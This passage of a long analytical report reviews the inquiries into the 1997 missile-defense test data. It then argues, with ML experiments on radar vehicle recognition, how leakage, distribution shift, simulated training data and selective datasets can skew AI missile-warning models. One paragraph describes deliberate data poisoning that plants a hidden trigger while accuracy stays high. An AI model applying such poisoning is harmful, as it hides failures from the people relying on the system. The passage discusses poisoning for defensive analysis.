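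The team's assignment was also narrow. The director of the missile-defense organization wrote in 1998 that the team's purpose was "to provide confidence" to the program's manager that Boeing's kill vehicle would perform as required. The team still called the software fragile, but its report did not mention that the sensor had overheated or that its power supply was noisy.

Godfrey concluded that the report should have discussed both problems. The two Lincoln Laboratory authors replied that they had written for about ten people, and that those involved in the flight already knew about the sensor. That defense is reasonable for the engineers, but the intended readers also included Justice Department officials, who had to judge a fraud case and would have needed the warning more.

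### Why the Justice Department stayed out

The Justice Department announced in March 1999 that it would not join the lawsuit. It relied mainly on the two technical reviews but also consulted two Army offices. It asked the Army Space and Missile Defense Command, which held the contract, whether the Army would have paid Boeing's bills if the companies had misrepresented the software. Citing the same two reviews, the command answered that it did not consider the bills false claims. It added that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts".

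The Army Legal Services Agency recommended that the Justice Department stay out of the case, citing conversations with the investigators and Schwartz's wishes. But the lead investigator told GAO that his team had made no such recommendation, and Justice officials agreed that Schwartz had consistently wanted their help. The Army lawyer handling the case had not read either technical review. Agency officials thought the command's letter had probably influenced their own.

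Justice had four opinions in favor of staying out, but they rested largely on two studies, and neither study had run TRW's software on the flight's raw signals. Suppose an error in processing the signals made the software look good, and any review starting from the raw signals had an even chance of finding it. Four independent reviews of that kind would all miss the error one time in 16. Four reviewers who never looked at the raw signals would all miss it every time, however careful they were.

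The decision is also weak evidence of whether Schwartz was right. Under a "best efforts" contract, the Army could owe Boeing the money even if the software worked badly. Walker noted that Justice could legally have proceeded without the Army's support, but a fraud case is harder to win when the supposed victim says it was not cheated. Schwartz could continue alone, though Army officials told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of such suits succeed without Justice's help.

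### Postol's letter and the fight over secrecy

During the investigation, the service's investigator blacked out parts of a draft of the engineering team's report and gave a copy to Schwartz so she could help him. A copy later reached Postol, who attached it to his May 2000 letter to the White House. A committee that examined MIT's handling of the affair reported that the redacted version was missing words, whole paragraphs, numbers, equations and graph labels (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006, *Report to the Provost*).

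Postol was clearly independent, since nobody in the program employed him or chose his questions. But he had to rely on this damaged document, and its missing graph scales contributed to his mistake about the warhead's oscillation. In June 2000, 53 members of Congress asked the FBI to investigate his charges. The FBI replied in May 2001, attributing some of the discrepancies he had found to the "crucial scientific information" missing from his copy. It reported no criminal fraud or cover-up.

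The Missile Defense Agency later determined that the investigator lacked the authority to release the draft and had left secret information in it. The agency classified the redacted version as secret. The Pentagon also tried to classify parts of Postol's letter after he sent it, and security agents asked MIT to collect the copies on its premises. MIT's president and provost considered this unreasonable because many of the documents were already on the web, and they negotiated a compromise.

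Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked GAO whether the Pentagon was using classification to stifle public debate. GAO answered in June 2001 that officials had followed the presidential order on classified information. The FBI found that Postol's letter contained classified material, although he had believed it was unclassified.

Those findings establish that officials followed the rules, but the secrecy still damaged the debate. The public could read Postol's criticism but not the government's classified rebuttals, which also made it harder for officials to defend the program.

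### Auditors who did not rule on fraud

In July 2000 Representative Howard Berman and Senator Charles Grassley asked GAO to review Schwartz's allegations and determine whether TRW or anyone connected with it had falsified or covered up test data. During that review, GAO changed the question to whether the contractors had disclosed the flight's key results and limitations. Walker explained that a court would decide the question of false claims in Schwartz's lawsuit, and that GAO had a policy of not interfering with pending cases. Markey requested a separate audit based on Postol's allegations.

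GAO accurately reported that the contractors had disclosed the main problems in writing by April 1998, but it did not judge whether the claim made in August 1997 was misleading, which the later disclosure does not settle. Walker also wrote that the auditors had seen no need to compare the dates of the disclosures with those of Schwartz's allegations.

The Pentagon slowed GAO's audit, which lasted about 18 months. GAO requested key documents, including Nichols's evaluations and the engineering team's response to Postol, on 14 September 2000 and received them on 9 January 2001. As the MIT committee noted, GAO stated that it had not replicated the team's evaluation and could not vouch for its accuracy.

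The two audits nevertheless gave the public its most complete account of the flight, and the Defense Department accepted their findings. The official who signed off on them told Godfrey that the department accepted them because the reports did not criticize the missile-defense organization's conduct or recommend any substantive action.

### Ghoshroy's objections and GAO's reply

Subrata Ghoshroy, a technical analyst on the audits, thought they should have been much harsher. In December 2005 he wrote to Berman that GAO had found and suppressed evidence of false statements and manipulated data. He blamed the agency's lawyers for changing the question. He also said the lawyers had kept the report from disclosing how much money the missile-defense organization paid the engineering team's institutions. He saw another conflict of interest at Lincoln Laboratory because he believed TRW's software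 was based on concepts the laboratory had developed.

GAO (2006) rejected these charges in a letter to Berman and Grassley. It said that the other technical staff on the audit unanimously disagreed with Ghoshroy and that he had signed the report himself. It argued that funding alone would not show that the team was biased, and that the amount would mean little without each institution's total federal income. Ghoshroy had also charged that Boeing falsely claimed to exceed the required detection distance. GAO replied that the requirement was Boeing's own and that the sensor had detected the target at that distance.

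Three internal reviews had also failed to substantiate Ghoshroy's complaints. The longest, by the agency's inspector general, took five months and included interviews with 23 employees. Ghoshroy had alleged that a lawyer told staff to shred documents if necessary, but none of the others remembered this, and a check of the files found nothing missing. According to GAO, he also acknowledged having no specific evidence of fraud.

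GAO has the better case on the shredding, because it checked the files as well as people's memories. Its case that someone independent had examined the dispute is weaker, because the three reviewers were its inspector general, whom the head of GAO appoints, its quality chief, and a retired senior official who worked for it as a consultant. Ghoshroy's signature doesn't prove much either, since a relatively junior analyst may sign a report he dislikes.

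Congress had asked its own auditors about fraud, but they answered a different question. Walker wrote that, in hindsight, the agency should not have accepted the lawmakers' original request while the lawsuit was pending.

### The state secrets privilege

The court that GAO had deferred to never decided the question. In January 2003 the Defense Department invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if its release would endanger national security. The judge must dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence. The department said disclosure would reveal how the United States tells warheads from decoys.

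Congressman Howard Berman and Senator Grassley, who had sponsored the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act, warned the attorney general against misusing the state secrets privilege. In a press release from his office, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), Berman argued that a court could hear at least some of the allegations without secret documents, because GAO had published an unclassified report on the same events and the Defense Department had reviewed it.

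The court dismissed the case that February, along with a similar suit Schwartz had filed against Raytheon in 2001. She appealed the Raytheon dismissal, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld it in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005). The appeals court found that she had not shown how the parties could litigate without privileged material. It also noted that the government has broad power to dismiss a suit brought in its name.

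Berman's argument is strongest for a narrow claim, such as that the August 1997 report should have said the analysis used only a third of the signals. A judge could probably have decided that from unclassified papers. But to show that the omission hid a failure, Schwartz would have needed the signals and the reference data, which the government had good reason to protect. The dismissals don't vindicate TRW or Raytheon, because no court weighed the evidence against them.

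### MIT's blocked investigation

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, so Postol took his complaint about the engineering team's report to the university's president in May 2001. The provost asked Edward Crawley, an aerospace professor with a security clearance, to find out whether the complaint deserved a full investigation. In his first draft, Crawley concluded that it did not. He changed his recommendation after two detailed responses from Postol. In his final report of November 2002, he listed six unresolved questions but did not find that anyone had committed misconduct.

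MIT chose to use outside investigators with security clearances, but in May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let them see classified documents. One reason it gave was the state secrets claim in Schwartz's lawsuits. Its director called Postol's allegations "an attempt to misuse the academic research process". The agency added that GAO and the FBI had already established that there was no fraud or misconduct in the team's report.

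GAO had not established this, because it had deliberately avoided the question of fraud and had not repeated the team's work. MIT raised a similar objection, that neither agency had addressed its six questions. By this stage the inquiries were blocking one another. GAO had left fraud to the court, the Pentagon's secrecy claim had ended the court case, and the Pentagon then cited both that claim and GAO's audit as reasons to stop MIT's inquiry.

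The impasse lasted until early 2006, when the Pentagon assigned Godfrey, an Air Force research director, to investigate. Canizares and colleagues estimated the total delay at 39 to 45 months and attributed most of it to the government. But MIT had also taken ten months to start its inquiry and had given a complex case to a single professor. Postol's allegations kept changing, and he repeatedly broke the confidentiality of the process. The committee acknowledged that some might credit the resulting publicity with pushing MIT and the Pentagon to act.

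Godfrey and Augustine interviewed 49 people and could read the classified record. They could not force anyone to testify, but only one person refused. They were limited more by faded memories and the death of one key participant. Godfrey worked for the Defense Department, which had an interest in the outcome, although he criticized the department for the delay and for overstating what the flight had shown.

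Godfrey's January 2007 report cleared the two Lincoln Laboratory authors of misconduct. MIT News announced that the allegations against them were unsubstantiated, but a year later an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), still accused the laboratory's managers of scientific fraud. The report did not settle the charges against Boeing and TRW, and ten years after the flight nobody outside the two companies had repeated the full analysis from the raw signals.

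### The Pentagon's test director

Most of these inquiries began only after someone made an accusation. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by contrast, routinely assesses weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The director's office does not run the programs it assesses, and its staff can see classified results. Most of the inquiries into the 1997 flight lacked this combination of access and independence.

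The office was little help in that dispute because operational testing comes late in a weapon's development. Walker pointed out that such testing would not normally cover the first of more than 20 planned flights. The office was more useful once the intercept tests began, when Coyle documented their artificial conditions without help from a whistleblower. But he could only advise, and President Bush ordered the system deployed before the program had carried out many of his recommendations.

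The office is also part of the Pentagon, so a defense secretary can weaken it. Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had decided to close it. Sources told her publication that the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome testing were at least part of the reason. The office survived with cuts, and in March 2026 it still published its criticism of unrealistic missile-defense tests.

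By the end of August, the Pentagon had ended the public weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon said the cuts to the office would save money, while critics warned that they could lead to costly mistakes.

The claim about Golden Dome comes from unnamed sources, so it deserves the same caution as the 1993 beacon story. In December 2024, the office had enough authority to reject the Missile Defense Agency's test plan. Whatever the motive for the cuts, the office could formally keep such powers over Golden Dome and still have too few people to use them well.

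The loss of public reports is especially serious for Golden Dome because its first large tests were mainly of software and data links, according to DefenseScoop. Outsiders have little chance of judging these without an independent account, though they can often learn whether an interceptor hit its target.

### Channels, findings and limits

| Channel | What it found or achieved | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
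| Anonymous officials, 1993 | Made the deception plan public | Apparently wrong about the beacon, and nine years late |
| Aspin's inquiry and GAO's audit, 1993–1994 | A real hit, an abandoned plan to fake one, and a brighter target | Came after the decisions that relied on the test |
| Schwartz, from 1996 | Warned that the filter did not work, and set off the later inquiries | Had a personal stake, and lost access to TRW's data |
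| Defense Criminal Investigative Service, 1996–1999 | Prompted two reviews and fuller disclosure, but no charges | Relied on Schwartz for technical advice |
| Nichols, 1997 | The software met its requirement in 45 of 48 simulated cases | Worked for the project office, and did not use the flight's signals |
| Phase One Engineering Team, 1998–1999 | Agreed with TRW's result, but called the software fragile | Insiders who used the contractors' inputs |
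| Justice Department, 1999 | Declined to join the lawsuit | Relied on the same two reviews |
| Postol, from 2000 | Drew public attention to how easily decoys might defeat the sensor | Worked from a redacted draft |
| FBI, 2001 | No criminal fraud or cover-up | Left the scientific dispute open |
| GAO on classification, 2001 | Officials followed the rules | Did not make the evidence public |
| GAO on the 1997 flight, 2002 | The contractors had disclosed the main problems by April 1998 | Did not rule on fraud or repeat the analysis |
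| Schwartz's lawsuits, 1996–2005 | No ruling on the evidence | State secrets privilege |
| MIT and Godfrey, 2002–2007 | No misconduct by the Lincoln Laboratory authors | Long delay, and no authority to judge the contractors |
| Pentagon test director | Documented unrealistic intercept tests | Can only advise on deployment, and has lost staff and its public reports |

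## What skewed data do to an AI warning model

Reviewers of TRW's software could dispute individual expected values because engineers had calculated each one. A warning model learns its expectations from examples, so anyone who doubts it has to examine the examples and the test. Information from the test may have leaked into the training, the model may meet conditions in use that its training lacked, or the developers may have kept mostly the examples on which a system did well. A model with any of these faults can still score very well on its developers' tests.

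### Where missile warning uses machine learning

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated. Computers detect and track possible launches, and human operators judge what the detections mean.

FORGE, a new ground system that processes data from warning satellites, is the best candidate for machine learning already in service. Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, reports that a squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. The evidence that this software uses AI comes from SciTec, the company that wrote it. SciTec announced that it was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said this helped the system detect stealthier threats sooner (SciTec, 2025). It did not specify which decisions the models make, and it had reason to make the software sound advanced, because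 ten days earlier it had announced plans to sell itself to another company.

An official article by Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes FORGE's parts and data sources at length without mentioning AI. According to the article, FORGE will support the squadron that runs the round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027. Machine learning is probably used on data from warning satellites, but the public evidence does not show that it already helps decide whether the United States is under attack.

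The Space Force has described another project, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, in more detail. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software weighs dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to distinguish real events from false alarms. In a study of more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it could have removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event.

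What the software does with a doubtful track is less clear. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events operators see. But a manager at Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET that the software would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. A mistake by the software could become a missed warning if it hides the track, but the operator has a chance to catch the mistake if the track is only labeled.

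The Space Force expected to accept the software in early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. Both dates were plans, and in November 2026 Agahi still described the project as one that Northrop had been developing in 2024 and that might succeed.

Other uses are proposals. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in September for software to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data. The office wanted results within five seconds and alerts that could go to either human analysts or automated systems. According to the request, existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". Senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in commanding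 Golden Dome, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

### What the models can learn from

Developers can use recordings of launches that satellites and radars happened to observe, including space launches, other countries' missile tests and missiles fired in regional wars. Northrop's false-track software learned from this kind of real-world data. The recordings are authentic, but someone has to label each one as a missile or a false alarm, and the label may be wrong.

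Data from test flights are better labeled because the testers know what they launched and when. But there are few test flights, and the testers choose the missile, the place and usually the weather.

Simulations can supply as many examples as a developer wants, including launches that nobody has seen. Developers need simulated radar data because measuring every case is impractical. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, explain that a vehicle's radar signature changes with the viewing angle, the radar, the ground under the vehicle, and even the position of a gun turret. A simulation can cover all these combinations, but only as its designers understand them.

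None of these sources contains a nuclear attack. Sensors have recorded useful data from real attacks with conventional missiles, but a large nuclear attack could involve many more launches at once, unfamiliar missiles and efforts to blind the sensors. Developers can simulate these conditions, but the model will then learn their assumptions about an attack. Agahi mentions a proposal to check a suspected launch by comparing its infrared signature with those of known missiles. This could help expose a false alarm, but it would help less with a missile whose signature nobody has recorded.

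### Leakage from the test into the training

Leakage happens when information from the test reaches the training, so that the test no longer measures how the model handles something new. It can easily happen by accident:

1. A satellite records 50 launches and takes 100 images of each.
2. Developers mix all 5,000 images and pick 20 percent at random for the test.
3. An image taken one second after another shows almost the same thing. The chance that both of a test image's neighbors also landed in the test is 0.2², or 4 percent, so about 96 percent of test images have a near copy in the training data.
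4. The model recognizes the near copies and scores, say, 99 percent. On a launch it has never seen, it might be right 70 percent of the time.

Developers would not detect this fault from ordinary accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly, because leakage raises accuracy. They could find it by putting all the data from each launch into either the training set or the test set.

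Leakage can also occur through repeated testing. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and test them all on the same 100 launches. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will typically score about 95 percent. Developers who report that score overstate the model's accuracy, because they used the same test to choose it. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller. Adjusting TRW's reference data to a flight and then scoring the same flight again would have been the same kind of leak.

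### Recognizing vehicles with the vehicles removed

Missile-warning data are mostly secret, so the most useful public experiments come from a related field, the recognition of vehicles in radar images. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which forms a picture from echoes collected by a moving antenna. The standard dataset, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows ten types of military vehicle. Researchers usually train networks on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, where the networks identify about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly.

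Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of this score depends on the vehicles. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-pixel-wide image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, averaged over three training runs, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

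For each type of vehicle, the surrounding ground evidently looked alike in the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's brightness varied from one vehicle type to another but matched between training and test. All the vehicles stood on flat grass, but the height and moisture of grass can change its radar echo. The collection details that might explain the pattern are not public.

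Shaya's experiment shows that the background can be enough to identify the right answer, but a network given the whole image might rely on the vehicle instead. Li and colleagues tested this possibility on eight networks using the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors. Suppose a network's score for the right answer is 0 with everything hidden, 6 with only the vehicle visible, 4 with only the background visible, and 8 with both. The background adds 4 if it is revealed first and 2 if it is revealed second, for an average of 3. The vehicle adds 6 or 4, for an average of 5. The background's share is therefore 3 out of 8, or 37.5 percent.

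For the real networks, Li and colleagues counted the vehicle's radar shadow as a third contributor and found that the background's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also had the highest background share, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the grass in the background.

The team then altered the brightness of the ground to remove the telltale ratio. The networks relied less on the background, but the large ones still used its texture. Removing a known clue may therefore leave others in place.

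Specialists already know about this flaw. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists it among MSTAR's major faults and notes that MSTAR remained the standard benchmark despite them. Shaya traces the first demonstrations to 2004 and 2005. The test score could not reveal the problem because the same clue worked in both training and testing. Researchers found it by hiding the vehicle, which takes little more than another training run.

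### A change of scene

Distribution shift means that the examples a model is given in use differ from those it was trained on. A clue that worked in training may then stop working or lead the model to the wrong answer. The background clue in MSTAR would fail if the vehicles were parked elsewhere, but MSTAR can't be used to show this because it has no second location.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya used both of its official ways of dividing the images into training and test sets. One is random. The other uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training, and a factory area, a city and woodland for testing.

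| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random division | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the new scenes, the network did better with the background hidden, because the background had become misleading. On spare images from the two scenes it had trained on, the same network scored 96.8 percent, so a developer who tested only on those images would have had no warning that its performance would collapse in new scenes.

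The background cannot explain the whole drop, because accuracy with the vehicle alone also fell, from 94.7 percent in the familiar scenes to 30.8 percent in the new ones. Leakage may explain some of the drop. Shaya warns against dividing such images at random between training and test sets, because views of one vehicle from neighboring angles are nearly identical. The collection's own random division seems to have the same problem, so the starting accuracy of 90.8 percent may be too high. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from leakage and how much from the change of scene.

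Pretraining on more radar data did not fix the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the first network's 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images but scored 79.2 percent with the vehicle removed, nearly six points more than the first network. In the new scenes it got only 16.8 percent of the whole images right. The two networks' ranking on the new scenes may depend on how they were trained, since the makers of that collection had found the opposite order.

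Viewing angle had a similar effect. Shaya trained networks on 14 combinations of downward angles, always with the same number of images, and tested them at the angles left out. The networks averaged about 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the images over more angles did not help.

These percentages don't carry over to missile warning, where a satellite watching a bright exhaust plume has an easier task in some ways than a radar telling one truck from another. But warning models will also face shifts in their data. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program while it prepares to field a new generation. A model trained on the old satellites' recordings would have learned both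 how missiles look and how those sensors recorded them. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes radar images as highly sensitive to changes in sensor, resolution or viewing angle.

Better sensors can also produce more false tracks because they pick up fainter things, Northrop's manager told C4ISRNET. And new weapons can look different. Sodders writes that the hypersonic weapons Russia and China are developing appear dimmer on radar and that some can maneuver. Northrop planned to add foreign countries' new weapons to the training as they appeared, but that helps only after someone has observed them or made a good guess.

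Even without knowing the right answers, operators can sometimes notice that incoming signals differ from the training data, for example if their average brightness changes. To learn how many mistakes the model makes on these signals, they need new examples with correct labels.

### Training on simulations and testing on real images

When a model trained on simulations is used on real data, the data differ from what it learned on. Camus, Houssay and colleagues, a French team with defense-ministry funding, measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They ran ordinary 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, taken from the internet, through two simulators. One, MOCEM, calculates only the main kinds of radar reflection. The other, Salsa, traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. They then trained recognition models in the same way on each set of simulated images and tested them on the real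 ones.

The models scored 80.6 percent after training on MOCEM's images and 86.4 percent after training on Salsa's. Training on both raised the score to 87.9 percent. The vehicles, materials and learning method were the same, so the gap of almost six points between the first two scores came from the simulators' assumptions about physics. The models trained on both did worst on two similar tanks, the T62 and the T72, and mistook 20 percent of the real T72 images for T62s.

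In a follow-up, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, changed only the simulated ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, which alters the signature:

| Ground in the training simulations | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
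| Flat ground | 79.4% |
| One kind of rough ground | 82.3% to 86.4%, depending on the roughness |
| Nine kinds of rough ground, mixed | 86.5% |

Leaving out one detail, as a designer reasonably might, thus lowered the score by up to about 8.5 points. Mixing many kinds of ground in the simulations worked as well as using the best single kind, and the team didn't need to know in advance what the real ground was like. This is good evidence that varied simulations can make up for some ignorance of real conditions. Averaging the predictions of five mixed-ground models raised the score slightly, to 87 percent.

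The team also tested the mixed-ground models on simulated images, with new ground surfaces and small distortions added to make the task harder. The models averaged about 94 percent accuracy on these images but 87 percent on real ones, so they made roughly twice as many errors as the simulated test suggested. Accuracy on simulated tests does not reveal this gap, even when the testers try to allow for it. The team found it by using real measurements from MSTAR. A developer who simulates a nuclear attack has no real attack for the same comparison.

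These experiments may also make the simulations look slightly better than they are, because the team knew which ten vehicles would appear and imitated the MSTAR radar's resolution and noise. But the team reported similar results on another set of real images, which showed different vehicles, came from a different radar, and were new to the people who trained the models.

### Keeping the examples that worked

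A sensible decision can skew a dataset toward examples the model will handle well. Suppose a program has recordings of 100 launches, of which 80 are clear and 20 are faint or broken up by cloud. Engineers drop the 20 because they cannot label them confidently. The developers then train and test the model only on clear launches.

If the model is right about 99 percent of clear launches and half of the faint ones, its accuracy on a mixture like the original, with 80 percent clear launches and 20 percent faint, would be about 89 percent. The developers will measure 99 percent because they test only on the launches they kept. Rechecking that score won't expose the fault, since it is correct for those launches. They would have to count the launches they left out, much as a reader of the early intercept tests has to know that decoys were removed.

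Records can also be selective without anyone deciding what to leave out. If an older warning system missed a launch, there may be no track to label. A model trained on that system's records then inherits its blind spots, and a test drawn from the same records has them too.

The SAMPLE radar collection is an example of how favorable selection affects scores. It pairs real images of ten vehicles with simulated ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues point out that it covers only viewing directions from 10 to 80 degrees around each vehicle, which leaves out the straight front, side and rear views that may be hardest. Its makers also used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to match the simulations to them. Other researchers trained models on the simulated images, and these models scored almost 95 percent on the real ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues had earlier found that results fell to 66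 percent in a slightly less favorable setting. Nobody has suggested that SAMPLE's makers intended to inflate scores.

Leaving examples out of the training data can do more harm than just leaving a gap in what the model learns. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken from two downward angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and tested them on images taken at 60. Thirty types of vehicle had training images at both angles, and ten had them only at 15. Shaya repeated this with different groups of ten until every type had been limited to 15 degrees.

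The networks recognized the ten incomplete types only 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at 60 degrees. They seem to have learned to classify anything viewed from 60 degrees as one of the thirty types that had training images at that angle. They labeled 89.5 percent of the incomplete types' images as one of those thirty, whereas random guessing would have done so 75 percent of the time.

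Whether accuracy reveals the gap depends on which images are in the test. The model scored 68.6 percent on the thirty complete types and 9.0 percent on the ten types with no training images at that angle. If all forty types appear equally often in the test, the overall score is (30 × 68.6 + 10 × 9.0) / 40, or about 54 percent, and a breakdown by type shows which types have low scores. If the developers also have no test images of the ten types at that angle, they will see only the 68.6 percent.

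A warning model might have a similar problem with a missile that its training data show from only a few directions. It could report a familiar missile or a harmless rocket with high confidence when it should have reported the object as unknown. For radar, Shaya suggests comparing each image's angle with that of the nearest training example of every candidate type, and passing the case to a human analyst if the gap is large.

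### Deliberate poisoning

The faults described so far can arise by accident, but an enemy can also corrupt the training data deliberately. An attacker might, for example, add a few dozen recordings in which a missile with a particular flicker is labeled "false alarm". The model could then classify every ordinary launch correctly and miss only missiles with that flicker, so its accuracy would stay high. Accidental skew isn't designed to escape notice, and testers have a fair chance of finding it by trying new sensors, places and missiles, but they are unlikely to stumble on a secret flicker. Defending against poisoning therefore depends more on controlling who can change the data and recording where each example came from. An enemy who learns that a model was never trained on launches from a certain direction can also exploit that gap without touching the data.

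### What a perfect score on 100 launches allows

Even with flawless data, a short test leaves much uncertain. Suppose a model classifies 100 test launches without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3 percent.

A model that is wrong 3 percent of the time would still get through a test of 100 launches without a mistake about one time in 20. A perfect score on that test therefore rules out error rates above about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, but no lower rates. A 3 percent rate would mean about nine errors over 300 launches in use. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 launches are too few to show it. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 launches in a row without an error.

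The calculation assumes that each launch is a separate trial. If the 100 launches include ten of each of ten missile types, and the model either always recognizes a type or never does, the test amounts to ten trials. The limit then rises from 3 percent to about 26 percent.

The calculated limit also assumes that the test launches resemble those the model will meet in use. If a tenth of the launches in use involved a new missile that the model always misses, the model would make at least 30 errors in 300 launches, despite its perfect test. A longer test with the old missiles would lower the calculated limit but would not reduce those errors.

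The false-track study included more than 100,000 tracks, but the number of real events among them matters more than the total. If the study had the same mixture as daily operations, with 1,200 false alarms for each real event, only about 83 of every 100,000 tracks were real. Discarding none of 83 real tracks is consistent with an error rate on real events of up to about 3.5 percent. That limit would be lower if the study had a larger share of real events than daily operations, which it may have had.

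With so few real events, overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure. A program that labels everything a false alarm would be right 1,200 times out of 1,201, or 99.9 percent of the time, but would miss every missile. A program that flags every real event and removes 80 percent of the false alarms would be only about 80 percent accurate. Developers therefore need to report missed launches and false alarms separately.

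Operators see 6,500 potential events a month, nearly all of them false, so they can measure closely how many false alarms the software removes. But they have no nuclear attacks on which to measure how often it misses one. With zero launches instead of 100, the formula can't rule out any error rate, even 100 percent. Operators can count missed test launches instead, but an attacker would try to make real launches look different.

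The imbalance can affect how developers adjust a model. Suppose software hides any track rated less than 10 percent likely to be a missile, and a manager raises the threshold to 20 percent. Operators will see fewer false alarms within days, and every monthly report will show the improvement. If the change would also make the software hide an unusual missile in an attack, the reports won't show that.

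## Whether the missile tests are a sound precedent for AI warning data

Nobody has shown publicly that skewed data have corrupted a US warning model, so the concern rests on an argument from precedent:

1. Strategic programs have skewed their own test data or hidden how easy a test was.
2. Program pressure helps to explain why they did so.
3. Warning models depend on data from programs with similar incentives.
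4. A trained model can carry the skew without showing it.
5. Outside checks on these programs are weak.

Therefore, defending warning data against enemies is not enough.

This conclusion requires only a realistic chance that a program will skew its own data and that nobody will notice in time. It can be true even if every current warning model works well and foreign agents are the greater danger.

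### Similar arguments about military AI

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make the closest published argument in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They warn that the Pentagon relies on AI vendors to assess their own products, which is a conflict of interest. Their precedent is the Patriot air-defense system. In 2003, Patriot batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that operators could not challenge the sensor readings when conditions differed from the designers' assumptions.

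The Patriot case shows what can happen once a military fields a system whose weaknesses nobody has identified. The missile-defense tests are a better precedent for an earlier stage, when a program's own choices can keep people from finding those weaknesses.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also treats part of the Cold War as a good example. It credits US nuclear researchers with working out the first methods for judging acceptable risk during an arms race, and warns that competition over AI is weakening such limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from CNA, a research organization that advises the US military, lists shortcomings in training data separately from adversary action against AI systems. That supports treating them as two problems, though it doesn't establish how likely either is.

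### The genuine hit and the unproven fraud

The 1984 test fits the argument's first premise, which includes hiding how easy a test was. GAO found that the Defense Department had brightened the target without telling Congress. But the interceptor did hit the target, and nobody has shown that the brightening misled a later engineer, so the test is evidence of a bad practice but not of the harm it might do.

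No one established fraud in the 1997 analysis, so we can't say that contractors are known to have cheated. This matters a great deal for judging Boeing and TRW but much less for judging the data, because skewed data mislead later users whatever the motive. The argument therefore doesn't depend on showing that anyone cheated.

A more serious weakness is that both disputes are famous because someone complained, so they can't show how often programs skew data. The first premise holds only in the sense that such things have happened. That is reason enough to check the data behind a system that might help leaders decide whether a nuclear attack is under way, but not to assume the data are bad.

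The evidence that incentives caused the problems is also mixed. The conclusion barely depends on it, because a defense designed only to keep enemies out would miss the problems whether they came from incentives or honest mistakes. Incentives matter mainly for predicting which programs will have trouble and which of their choices an auditor should check first.

### Whether warning programs are similar enough

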